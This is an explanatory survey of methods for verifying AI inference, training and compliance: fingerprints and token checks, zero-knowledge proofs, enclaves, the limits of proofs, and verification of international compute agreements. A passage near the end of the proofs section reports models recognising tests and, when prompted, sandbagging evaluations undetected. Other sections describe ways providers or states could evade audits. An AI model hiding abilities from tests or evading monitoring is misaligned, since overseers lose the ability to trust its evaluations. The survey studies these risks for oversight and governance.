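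A more serious weakness of TOPLOC is that a fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the large model over it once to get the fingerprint, and pass the check.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

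When the provider's token differs from the checker's top choice, the checker measures the gap between their totals. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "large", 7.30 for "big" and 4.10 for "red". If the provider sent "big", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it sent "red", the gap is 3.21, which is suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest providers.

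Token-DiFR could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest providers used different types of GPU, the standard version missed two small changes to a mixture-of-experts model: a slight increase in randomness, and a bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. It detected such changes when the checker used the same set-up as the provider.

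The provider does no extra computing for Token-DiFR, but it has to share its seed and its rule for choosing tokens. A customer can avoid needing these by asking for answers without randomness, as in the Feynman test, but a dishonest provider could then use the advertised model for those requests only.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint that detects 4-bit compression after two tokens and requires sending 25–75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model generated the text.

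### Who may hold the weights

All these forms of recomputation require a checker with the weights, so customers can use them only on public models.

A developer can still use them to check its own servers. Anthropic once had a bug that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. A routine comparison with a trusted copy of the model would probably have caught it sooner, but that comparison would not persuade an outsider who distrusts the company.

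An outsider can check a secret model only if the recomputation happens in a sealed room or an enclave that holds the weights and releases only whether the check passed. Researchers have proposed such rooms for agreements between states. Xia and colleagues describe a system for fine-tuning that commits to intermediate results and later reruns randomly chosen parts of the work in trusted hardware. The system added 11–36% overhead to training and, for a model with 14 billion weights, had to store 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples.

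### Proofs, recomputation, enclaves and encryption compared

Proving 0.1% of answers with FlashProve costs about as much as running every answer in an enclave. The enclave covers all the answers, including the one that turns out to be decisive, but unlike the proofs, it requires trust in the hardware. Recomputation is the cheapest way to check a sample if both sides can agree on where to keep the weights.

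Sampling can't make encrypted computation cheaper, because a question that the user leaves unencrypted is no longer secret.

| Method | Extra computing for each answer covered | What stays secret | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | About 70 to 95 times the original | The weights | The cryptography and the verifier's software |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | 41 to 50 times | Nothing for certain | The cryptography and the verifier's software |
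| Recomputation | About 1 time or less; software that gives identical results can also slow every answer, by 62% in one test | Nothing from the checker, unless a sealed room holds the weights | The computer that repeats the run |
| Secure enclave | Less than 7% | The weights and the user's question | The chip's manufacturer, the software and whoever guards the machine |
| Homomorphic encryption | Roughly 10,000 times, by one estimate | The user's question, and the weights if they stay with the provider | The cryptography, and the provider to run the right model |

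## What can a valid proof about an AI system fail to show?

A zero-knowledge proof establishes one precise statement, such as "the model with this commitment answered 97% of these 1,000 questions correctly". People who rely on the proof usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is safe, and they can reach the wrong conclusion about that even if the proof is valid.

### Test scores and missing files

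In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why tests can't establish one. A single bad run refutes the property, but proving it by testing would require a good run on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

Random tests can still support a weaker claim. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of such prompts. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. The test is also weak evidence about how the model responds to attackers, who search for prompts that produce harmful answers.

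Similarly, a proof that certain files were absent from the training data does not show that equivalent material was absent. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for items equivalent to the problems in two programming tests. An item was equivalent if anyone who learned to solve it could also solve the test problem. For example, one problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently worded function that does the same job.

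They found equivalents for all the problems in the MBPP test and 76% of those in the CodeForces test. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for short runs of identical text and acknowledges that this filter won't find a paraphrased or translated test question.

A developer could prove that no test question was in its training data and still have an inflated score, because the data could contain equivalents of those questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues added equivalents of questions from a reasoning test to training data, at a rate of about 4 in 10,000 items, accuracy on other questions from the same test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

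The proof would still rule out cruder errors such as exact copying. Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in one of Olmo 3's training sets, a problem the Olmo team has since fixed. A developer using that dataset could not have produced a valid proof that the test was absent.

### Exact claims, proxies and claims without a formula

Some claims in AI governance translate directly into a formal statement that a proof can cover. Others need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For a few, nobody has a formal statement.

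| Type | Claim | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations | The committed run stayed within the limit | Runs on undeclared compute |
| Exact | The approved model gave this answer | The committed weights produced it from this prompt | Whether the model deserved approval |
| Exact | These books were not in the training data | No record in the committed dataset matches the listed files | Summaries, translations and paraphrases |
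| Proxy | The model treats men and women equally | Approval rates on a committed test differ by less than 1 percentage point | Other definitions of fairness, and other applicants |
| Proxy | The model refuses dangerous requests | It refused 97% of a committed set | All other requests |
| No formal statement | The model does not manipulate people | At most, a chosen grader's verdict on some answers | Whether the grader was right |

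Liang and colleagues show that an auditor can easily swap one proxy for another by changing only the last formula in the proof. In their system, a fairness check is the difference between the model's losses on two sets of texts, a memorisation check is its loss on a single text, and a safety check can be its loss on a set of model refusals. The hard part is choosing a formula that measures the property it is named after.

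Two reasonable definitions of fairness can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 100 people makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies a definition that requires equal error rates, but it fails one that requires equal approval rates because it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A bank could choose to prove only the result that looked better. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which introduced ZkAudit, includes a censorship audit that also requires someone to define censorship as a function before anything can be proved about it.

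A proof can cover every input when engineers can write a full specification. Model checking is an established way to test whether a system meets a formal specification in every state it can reach. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a method for proving the result without disclosing the system. The method suits device controllers and software that limits what an AI model can do, for example by restricting which files it can open.

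*Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach to the software around a model, so its guarantees don't depend on the model's intentions. It excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because checking those requires interpreting what the model writes. It also describes how a specification can fail without the proof revealing it. If the template that defines safety has no field for some privileged action, the proof still succeeds even though that action isn't monitored.

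### Turning a legal duty into a provable check

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, worked through one legal duty in detail. They built ZKMLOps, software that organises existing proof systems into a repeatable audit. In their example, a bank uses a secret model to score borrowers' credit risk, and an auditor wants evidence that the scores come from the model the bank declared. The audit has five steps:

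1. The bank's engineers record the purpose of the audit, the proof system they chose and its weaknesses. The one in the example would not withstand a quantum computer, which they accept because the proof only has to last five to ten years.
2. The bank commits to the integer version of the model, together with the equations and lookup tables that the proof uses.
3. A Merkle root fixes a set of borrower records that the regulator has validated.
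4. The bank proves that the committed model calculated a given score from a record in that set.
5. The auditor checks the proof and combines it with other evidence before issuing a certificate.

The team ran the software with two proof systems on an Apple workstation. Proving one result from a credit model with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Running the model alone takes about 7 millionths of a second, so the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long, but this delay hardly matters when an auditor asks about a single decision. Image models with up to 3.5 million weights took about 8 seconds. The bank was hypothetical. The team tested only proofs of inference and left checks for biased datasets and for robustness to future work.

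The EU AI Act requires evidence of transparency, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems. A proof that a bank calculated a score correctly covers much less. It would still be valid if the bank's model unfairly rejected everyone from one district.

Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the auditor to check where the approved records came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and whether the bank's live service runs the committed model. They write that proofs move trust elsewhere rather than remove it. Rounding when a model is converted to integers can also change its results by up to 0.1%. If the bank rejects scores below 600, a borrower whose real score was 600.3 could have a proved score of 599.8.

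### True, complete and lawful data

This example depends on the regulator's validated records, because a commitment only prevents the data from being changed later. If the bank's file gives a borrower's income as $50,000 when she earns $80,000, the proof will certify a correct calculation from the wrong income.

One remedy is for someone closer to the facts to sign the data digitally. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the data since. A tax office could sign income statements, a hospital laboratory could sign its results, and a publisher could sign a list of the works it has licensed to an AI developer. The bank could then prove that it calculated a score from an income the tax office had signed, without revealing the income.

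A signature shows who vouches for a record, but that person may be wrong or lying. For example, an employer can sign a record that overstates a salary. Signing each record also doesn't show that the set is complete, since a bank presenting the records could leave out inconvenient ones. The source can prevent this by numbering its records and signing a statement of how many there are. Whether a developer obtained data lawfully depends on contracts and consent. A publisher's signature is good evidence of a licence if the publisher owned the rights, but a court may have to decide what the licence allows.

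Most of the text that language models learn from comes from unsigned web pages. A developer's own web crawler could sign what it downloads, but the developer controls the crawler, so the signature would not be independent evidence of where the data came from. For now, signing data at the source is realistic for licensed collections and official records, but much less so for most of a model's training data.

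### When a check needs a doctor or a laboratory

Signatures also help with checks that depend on an outside source. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to know that the conclusion is correct but should not see the records, and a physician has to assess the records to check it. In the second, a company has used AI to design a drug and wants to convince a business partner that it works without revealing the molecule's structure. Checking that the drug works requires a laboratory test.

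A normal zero-knowledge proof requires the whole check to be written as equations, and nobody has equations for a physician's judgement. Computer scientists model such a source as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chiesa and colleagues proved that a prover cannot always convince a verifier without revealing the secret, even when both can consult the oracle.

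The proof uses an artificial oracle, a table of random bits. If the secret is *m* bits long, the table has *m* columns and 2^*m* rows, each labelled with a different possible secret. The prover claims to know the label of a row that contains only zeros. In the drug example, the label is the molecule's structure, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed that test.

Anyone who knows the label can check the claim by reading *m* bits, but anyone who doesn't has to search. For *m* = 100, searching a billion rows would give less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding a row of zeros.

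Here is a small version with *m* = 3. The real table has no row of zeros, so any claim to know one is false. The altered table differs only in row 101.

| Row label | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 111 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

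Suppose someone has designed a protocol in which honest provers succeed and cheats fail. A cheat picks a label at random, say 101, and runs the honest prover's program with that label as its secret. When the program queries the oracle, the cheat supplies zeros for row 101 and passes on the real answers for all other rows. The program therefore sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the altered table were the real one.

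The verifier queries the real table, which differs from the altered one only in row 101. If it never queries that row, it receives the same messages and answers as in an honest exchange about the altered table, so it reaches the same verdict. The verifier must therefore query row 101 to accept the honest prover and reject the cheating one.

The verifier has to know the secret label to ask about row 101. It could not have found the label by searching, so it must have learned it from the prover's messages. It also learns the label when the prover is honest, because it can't tell an honest prover from a cheating one until it asks. A verifier that cheating provers can't fool therefore learns the secret.

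Chiesa and colleagues prove that some checks that consult an oracle have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the prover and verifier can work much longer than the check itself takes. The theorem holds in the random oracle model, a standard setting in which the oracle's answers are random but stay fixed once chosen. They also rule out a weaker guarantee, under which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover a complete secret that passes the check.

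### Why a second AI system does not help

The result extends to debate, a method proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for their judge. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the judge decides. If one of them is honest, the judge can check a long computation with little work, but debate offers no similar advantage for privacy.

If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge might cooperate, so the secret has to stay hidden from both. Chiesa and colleagues treat the opponent and the judge as a single verifier, and the argument about the table applies again. This step assumes that an honest opponent can do its part with a feasible amount of computing, so it doesn't cover debates that need a more powerful opponent.

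### Signed answers and the trust they need

The problem is that the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the oracle the same question. In Chiesa and colleagues' solution, the oracle signs each answer together with the question. The drug company sends its molecule to a laboratory, receives signed results and keeps them private. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has results for a molecule that passed every test and that the laboratory's signature on each is valid.

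Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so it can be part of a normal proof. The partner needs only the laboratory's public key and can check the proof quickly. This works for every check that consults an oracle, provided that the oracle signs its answers and suitable hash functions exist.

This arrangement requires a trusted signer. The laboratory sees the molecule, so it must be trusted to keep the molecule and its own signing key secret and to sign only genuine results. If the oracle is a database or an AI model, a secure enclave could do the signing. The medical example requires little extra trust because the physician has to read the records anyway. The drug company gives up more secrecy because it has to reveal its molecule to the laboratory, though at least not to a potential competitor.

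AI developers could use the same method for expert reviews. Suppose biologists have judged a model's answers about dangerous viruses, and the developer can't safely publish those answers. The biologists could sign their verdicts, and the developer could prove that the committed model wrote the answers they approved. The public would still have to trust that the biologists were competent and independent.

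The theorem does not affect proofs of ordinary computations, including test scores, model identity and training compute. It rules out only a method that works for every check that consults an oracle, so private proofs may still be possible for particular checks. One candidate is a check that tolerates a few wrong answers, because the verifier then needs to ask the oracle only a few questions. But those questions must not reveal the secret, and Chiesa and colleagues point out that asking whether a molecule binds to its target reveals the whole molecule.

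### Models that recognise a test

A proved score has all the weaknesses of the test that produced it. One of the most serious is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently in use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and didn't always mention it in its written reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI did not report that the model does this unprompted, and found it better aligned than its predecessor. But if a model did hide a dangerous ability, a zero-knowledge proof of its test result would still correctly certify the low score.

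Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this risk to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the tested and deployed software matched would not have exposed Volkswagen.

Even if a model can recognise when it is being tested, a proof that the tested and deployed models are the same prevents a simpler fraud, in which a developer tests one model and deploys another. Without that proof, nobody could be certain that the results of even a perfect test applied to the model people use. The proof also means that if researchers later discover that a model recognised a test, they know which deployed model is affected.

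But the commitment has to cover more than the weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only vetted users can access, has looser ones. A proof about the weights alone couldn't show which one was running. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it gives the model on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a certificate should cover the instructions and safeguards along with the weights.

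Auditors can partly avoid the problem of test recognition by having experts grade a random sample of answers to real customers' requests, each with a proof that the certified model wrote it. Because the requests are real, the model has no test to recognise. The graders would need the customers' consent or a way to work inside an enclave, and a random sample would probably miss very rare behaviour.

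## Could states use these tools to verify an agreement on AI?

States cannot yet use these tools to verify limits on AI training, but several research groups think they could within one to five years. Verification is hardest between rival states. A regulator can search a company's offices and punish it for lying, but if the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would have to check a country that can design its own chips, hide a data centre and order its companies to help it cheat.

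Neither state would show the other its models or trust the other's hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the hardware risk with a chip that researchers sabotaged by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The change added no circuits and left the layout the same, so it was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

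### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner must not reveal how the warhead works. Two systems, CIVET and TRIS, analysed a warhead's radiation inside isolated equipment and gave inspectors only a yes or no. Both sides then had to trust the electronics. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have produced no electronics for this purpose that both sides trust, except extremely simple chips.

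In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method for checking whether a warhead is genuine, which can work with non-electronic detectors. Neutrons pass through the warhead and reach a grid of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach one of them. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 7,000 counts, bringing the total to about 10,000. The owner preloads every other detector to reach the same total, so the inspector sees a uniform picture that reveals nothing about the design. A fake that let 4,000 neutrons reach the first detector would bring its total to 11,000, far outside the normal variation of about 100.

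The owner could try to cheat by preloading some detectors to suit a fake warhead. The inspector therefore assigns the sets of detectors to warheads at random, and includes a warhead that is almost certainly genuine because it comes from a deployed missile.

A treaty on AI would have to cover billions of computations a day rather than a few thousand objects. Inspectors couldn't check each one in person, so they would need a record of what the machines did.

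### Six layers and a shared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and others, describes six largely independent ways to check such an agreement. A full version of any one of them should be enough.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
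| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work adds up to the total | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
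| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If six independent layers each had only a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be less than 2%. In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. For example, a state that limited a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

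None of the six layers is a zero-knowledge proof. Cryptography appears mainly in the first layer, which includes secure enclaves, and in Baker and colleagues' preference for declarations that keep models and data confidential. They had estimated that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. They think states could probably circumvent all three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, but that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

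In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose two pieces of infrastructure. The first is narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres. A device that does only one thing is easier to inspect than a general processor. The second is a data centre that both states have verified, where they could run privacy-preserving computations whose results both would accept.

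They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses. On those assumptions, they judge that rules for computation in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, because weapons move around and armies won't open them to inspection.

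### One day at a monitored data centre

Cankaya describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. For example, a state might want to confirm that a rival's site, which has 200,000 AI chips and answers 17 billion requests a day, runs only models on an agreed list.

1. A user's question enters a group of a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves over the same link. Guards and sensors make sure that the group has no other connection to the outside.
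2. A network tap on the link hashes the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes. It adds no timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits.
3. The owner recalculates each hash from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. It also converts the tap's light signal to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. The tap receives a copy of the converted signal, so it can tell whether the owner changed a hash.
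4. The owner stores the traffic and writes a list of which hashes belong to which task.
5. That night, the rival picks 3,000 samples at random and sends its choice over a one-way link.
6. The owner loads the matching traffic into an audit room on the site, which has no open connection to the outside. The room contains three separate computer systems. Each state trusts one of them, and a third party trusts the other.
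7. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model, compares the answers, and checks that the agreement allows the model and its use. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree.

If all 3,000 samples pass, the rival can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the requests broke the rules. That could still be 17 million requests a day, but it is only about 200 chips' worth of work, far less than a large training run needs. A state that cheated on 0.1% of requests every day for a week would have less than one chance in a billion of passing every audit. Cankaya relies throughout on the point that the checks don't have to be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to succeed every time.

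A failed check is harder to interpret. If the owner can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it has failed the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, the owner may have lied, or a chip may have malfunctioned. The agreement would soon collapse if a rival treated every mismatch as cheating, but excusing every mismatch would deter nobody. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to the negotiators.

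The owner's secrets are also most at risk in the audit room, because computers that the rival trusts process model weights and users' data there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might need only three server racks, so the owner could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

Cankaya's design targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the whole system.

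### Why proofs are the second option

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the audit room, since no device the rival controls would process the owner's data. Cankaya still ranks them second because they take a lot of computing, standard proof systems reveal the model's architecture, and a proof about an integer version of the model might not match the answer the tap hashed.

The rival checks only a sample of requests, which reduces the computing needed for proofs. At the speed of zkLLM, which Cankaya uses for the calculation, 100 of the site's 200,000 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the rival could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

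With FlashProve, a single H100 could produce about 9,400 proofs a day. That is nearly as many as Cankaya expected from 100 GPUs, but FlashProve's proofs are for shorter texts and, by default, cover only one token of each. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Matching the chips' exact rounding is now the harder problem, and Peigné and colleagues are attempting this for training.

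### Undeclared compute

Proofs and reruns cover only the chips and workloads that a state declares, so a state could pass every audit and still break the agreement on ones it never reported. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this gap undermines nearly any restriction on AI research, including rules that don't mention compute, because a developer can always do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

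Undeclared work could take place inside a monitored data centre. One defence is to compare the site's power use with what its declared work should need. Another is to wipe the chips' memory. The inspector fills it with random data and then asks for the contents of random locations. If the right answers come back quickly enough, the machine must be holding the data in that memory rather than fetching it from elsewhere, so the memory has no room for anything else.

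The owner might also try to send results past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that stopping such leaks completely is unrealistic, but that shielding and jamming could keep them below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out the 810 GB of weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years, but the same channel could carry about 11 MB of text a day, or roughly ten novels. The defence would work well against the theft or secret training of a large model, but much less well against someone who wanted a few forbidden answers.

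A hidden data centre would escape all these checks. To look for one, inspectors can start by counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have the computing power needed for frontier AI, and that states can measure it. AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese agreement, would trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the proposal's planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors.

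In a world with 10 million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, about nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If they were all in one place, their power use would help inspectors find them, because even 16,000 H100s need more than 20 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A hundred sites with 1,500 chips each would be much harder to notice, and Harack and colleagues assume that developers could train a model across them with little loss of efficiency. Finding such sites would depend mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

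### The case for verifying only inference

A pause in training would be easier to check than a limit on it. Under inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models and train nothing. Data centres could then keep serving users during the pause.

Without such checks, a pause would be very expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

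Inference is also easier to monitor than training. A few hundred chips can serve a large model, and they need to exchange only prompts, answers and some routine data with the outside. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to tap much faster links or guard a much larger area. AI 2040 therefore recommends verifying inference first and training later.

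*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes measures, each of which would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer can finish loading a newly trained version of a model. Another is to rerun enough outputs that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. Developers might need a year to find ways around these measures, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

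Current equipment is far from meeting the first condition. The engineering company Amodo's first attempt to wipe a rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping storage drives outside the monitored racks would remove much of that problem, but Cankaya estimates that wiping the remaining memory in a group of chips would still take tens of minutes.

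### Objections to relying on inference checks

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. She thinks it has some use and accepts that training is probably harder to verify. But she argues that checks on training would let some of it continue within agreed limits, whereas inference-only checks suit a complete pause.

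This difference could decide whether states sign. A government might accept a ban on training runs above a certain size but refuse one that also stopped hospitals from adapting a model or researchers from training small models to study safety. If the available tools can verify only a total ban, negotiators can't offer the milder agreement.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning includes inference, because the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. A monitored data centre could run a permitted model, pass every rerun, and supply millions of attempts to a hidden site that trains on them. Models also use inference to write code and run experiments for AI researchers, so AI research could continue during a pause in training.

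These are good reasons to keep working on both kinds of verification, but they aren't reasons against starting with inference. Taps, reruns and tests for hidden workloads would also help check training, and a partial system could be ready sooner than a full one. States would have to add rules on who may use the permitted models and for what.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) proposes to address this problem by having companies log all their workloads, classify them by purpose and regularly publish the share in each category. An outside auditor would check the figures. Any work that makes AI more capable, including inference by a company's own coding agents, would count as capabilities research.

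In their example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a pacing agreement, it cuts research to 20% and raises the share for customers to 51%. A company would accept this more easily than switching the chips off, because they keep earning money. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect the delay alone to be enough and want to use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

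The proposal needs no new cryptography, but it depends on companies keeping honest logs and labelling projects sensibly. A company could rent chips elsewhere or describe capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company did not label as capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If the company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project. Someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research.

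They don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would still be far below 66%, so the audit could verify a large cut even if it couldn't enforce an exact cap.

The plan is designed for companies, and a government determined to cheat could order its companies and their auditor to lie. The plan could still help prepare for a treaty, because companies would already have complete logs and states could later check samples of them with taps and reruns.

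### Inspectors instead of new technology

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states don't need to wait for privacy-preserving tools. Inspectors from the United States and China could work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Capabilities research conducted under another name would be easier to recognise this way than with a network tap.

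Such inspectors would also learn much of what a rival wants to steal. States might accept this after a disaster, when preventing another seemed more important than secrecy. At other times, the tools make an agreement more likely because they reduce what each side has to reveal. They also allow far more checks, since no team of people could read a useful share of 17 billion requests a day.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no such system fully removes the need for trust. States would still have to rely on the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. AI 2040 needs coverage of about 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change.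 The objection applies to every arms treaty, and states have signed many. Verification gives the other side time to respond if a state leaves.

### What exists and who is building it

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the field as a small group of engineers. Most parts of the system exist only as prototypes or as products made for other purposes.

| Part | What exists | What is missing | Who is working on it |
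|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps; Frankfurt's stock exchange monitors its network with 60 devices | A version that withstands attacks by a state | Amodo, Cankaya |
| Filters for hidden messages in traffic | A prototype from Rice University | A simple version hard-wired into a chip | Open to new teams |
| Reruns of samples | Exact reruns of part of a small model; a pilot on Nvidia's H200 chips | Faster software, and support for training | Cankaya, Amodo |
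| Memory wipes | A first test | Wipes that take minutes instead of hours | Amodo |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | FlashProve, for integer models | Exact floating-point arithmetic | Anthropic and its partners, Peigné and colleagues |
| Protection of servers against tampering | Seals, cameras and sensors | Enclosures that factories can make in large numbers | TamperSec, Amodo |
| A mutually verified data centre | A proposal | A site, and equipment that both states accept | Harack and colleagues |

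Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also mentions a testbed of H100 chips at Lucid, another developer of verification technology. Testers have attacked the testbed, and this kind of test is more informative than a demonstration in which nobody tries to cheat.

Optical splitters pose a problem on the fastest links because they send part of the light to the tap, which weakens the signal that reaches the other chips. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as unresolved whether these links would then need amplifiers and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. Cankaya calls for a first demonstration on inference alone, which avoids the fastest links.

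Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for AI 2040 to take one to two years, while Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on data centres. Rapid progress since 2025 may explain part of the gap, but people who favour a plan also tend to underestimate how long it will take. Both estimates assume a serious effort, which would need far more engineers than the field has now.

Governments could begin that work before they agree on any limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

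## Do these tools give defenders in AI the advantage that encryption gave cypherpunks?

These tools give defenders part of the advantage that encryption gave cypherpunks. Forging a zero-knowledge proof is about as hard as breaking good encryption, and checking one takes seconds. But encryption protects the person who uses it, whereas a proof about an AI system mostly protects people other than the developer who pays for it, and a developer with something to hide can decline to prove anything.

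The cypherpunk argument applies best to people who want to use AI privately, since they both pay for the protection and benefit from it. The same privacy also makes it harder for a provider to notice a user planning an attack.

### The cypherpunk argument

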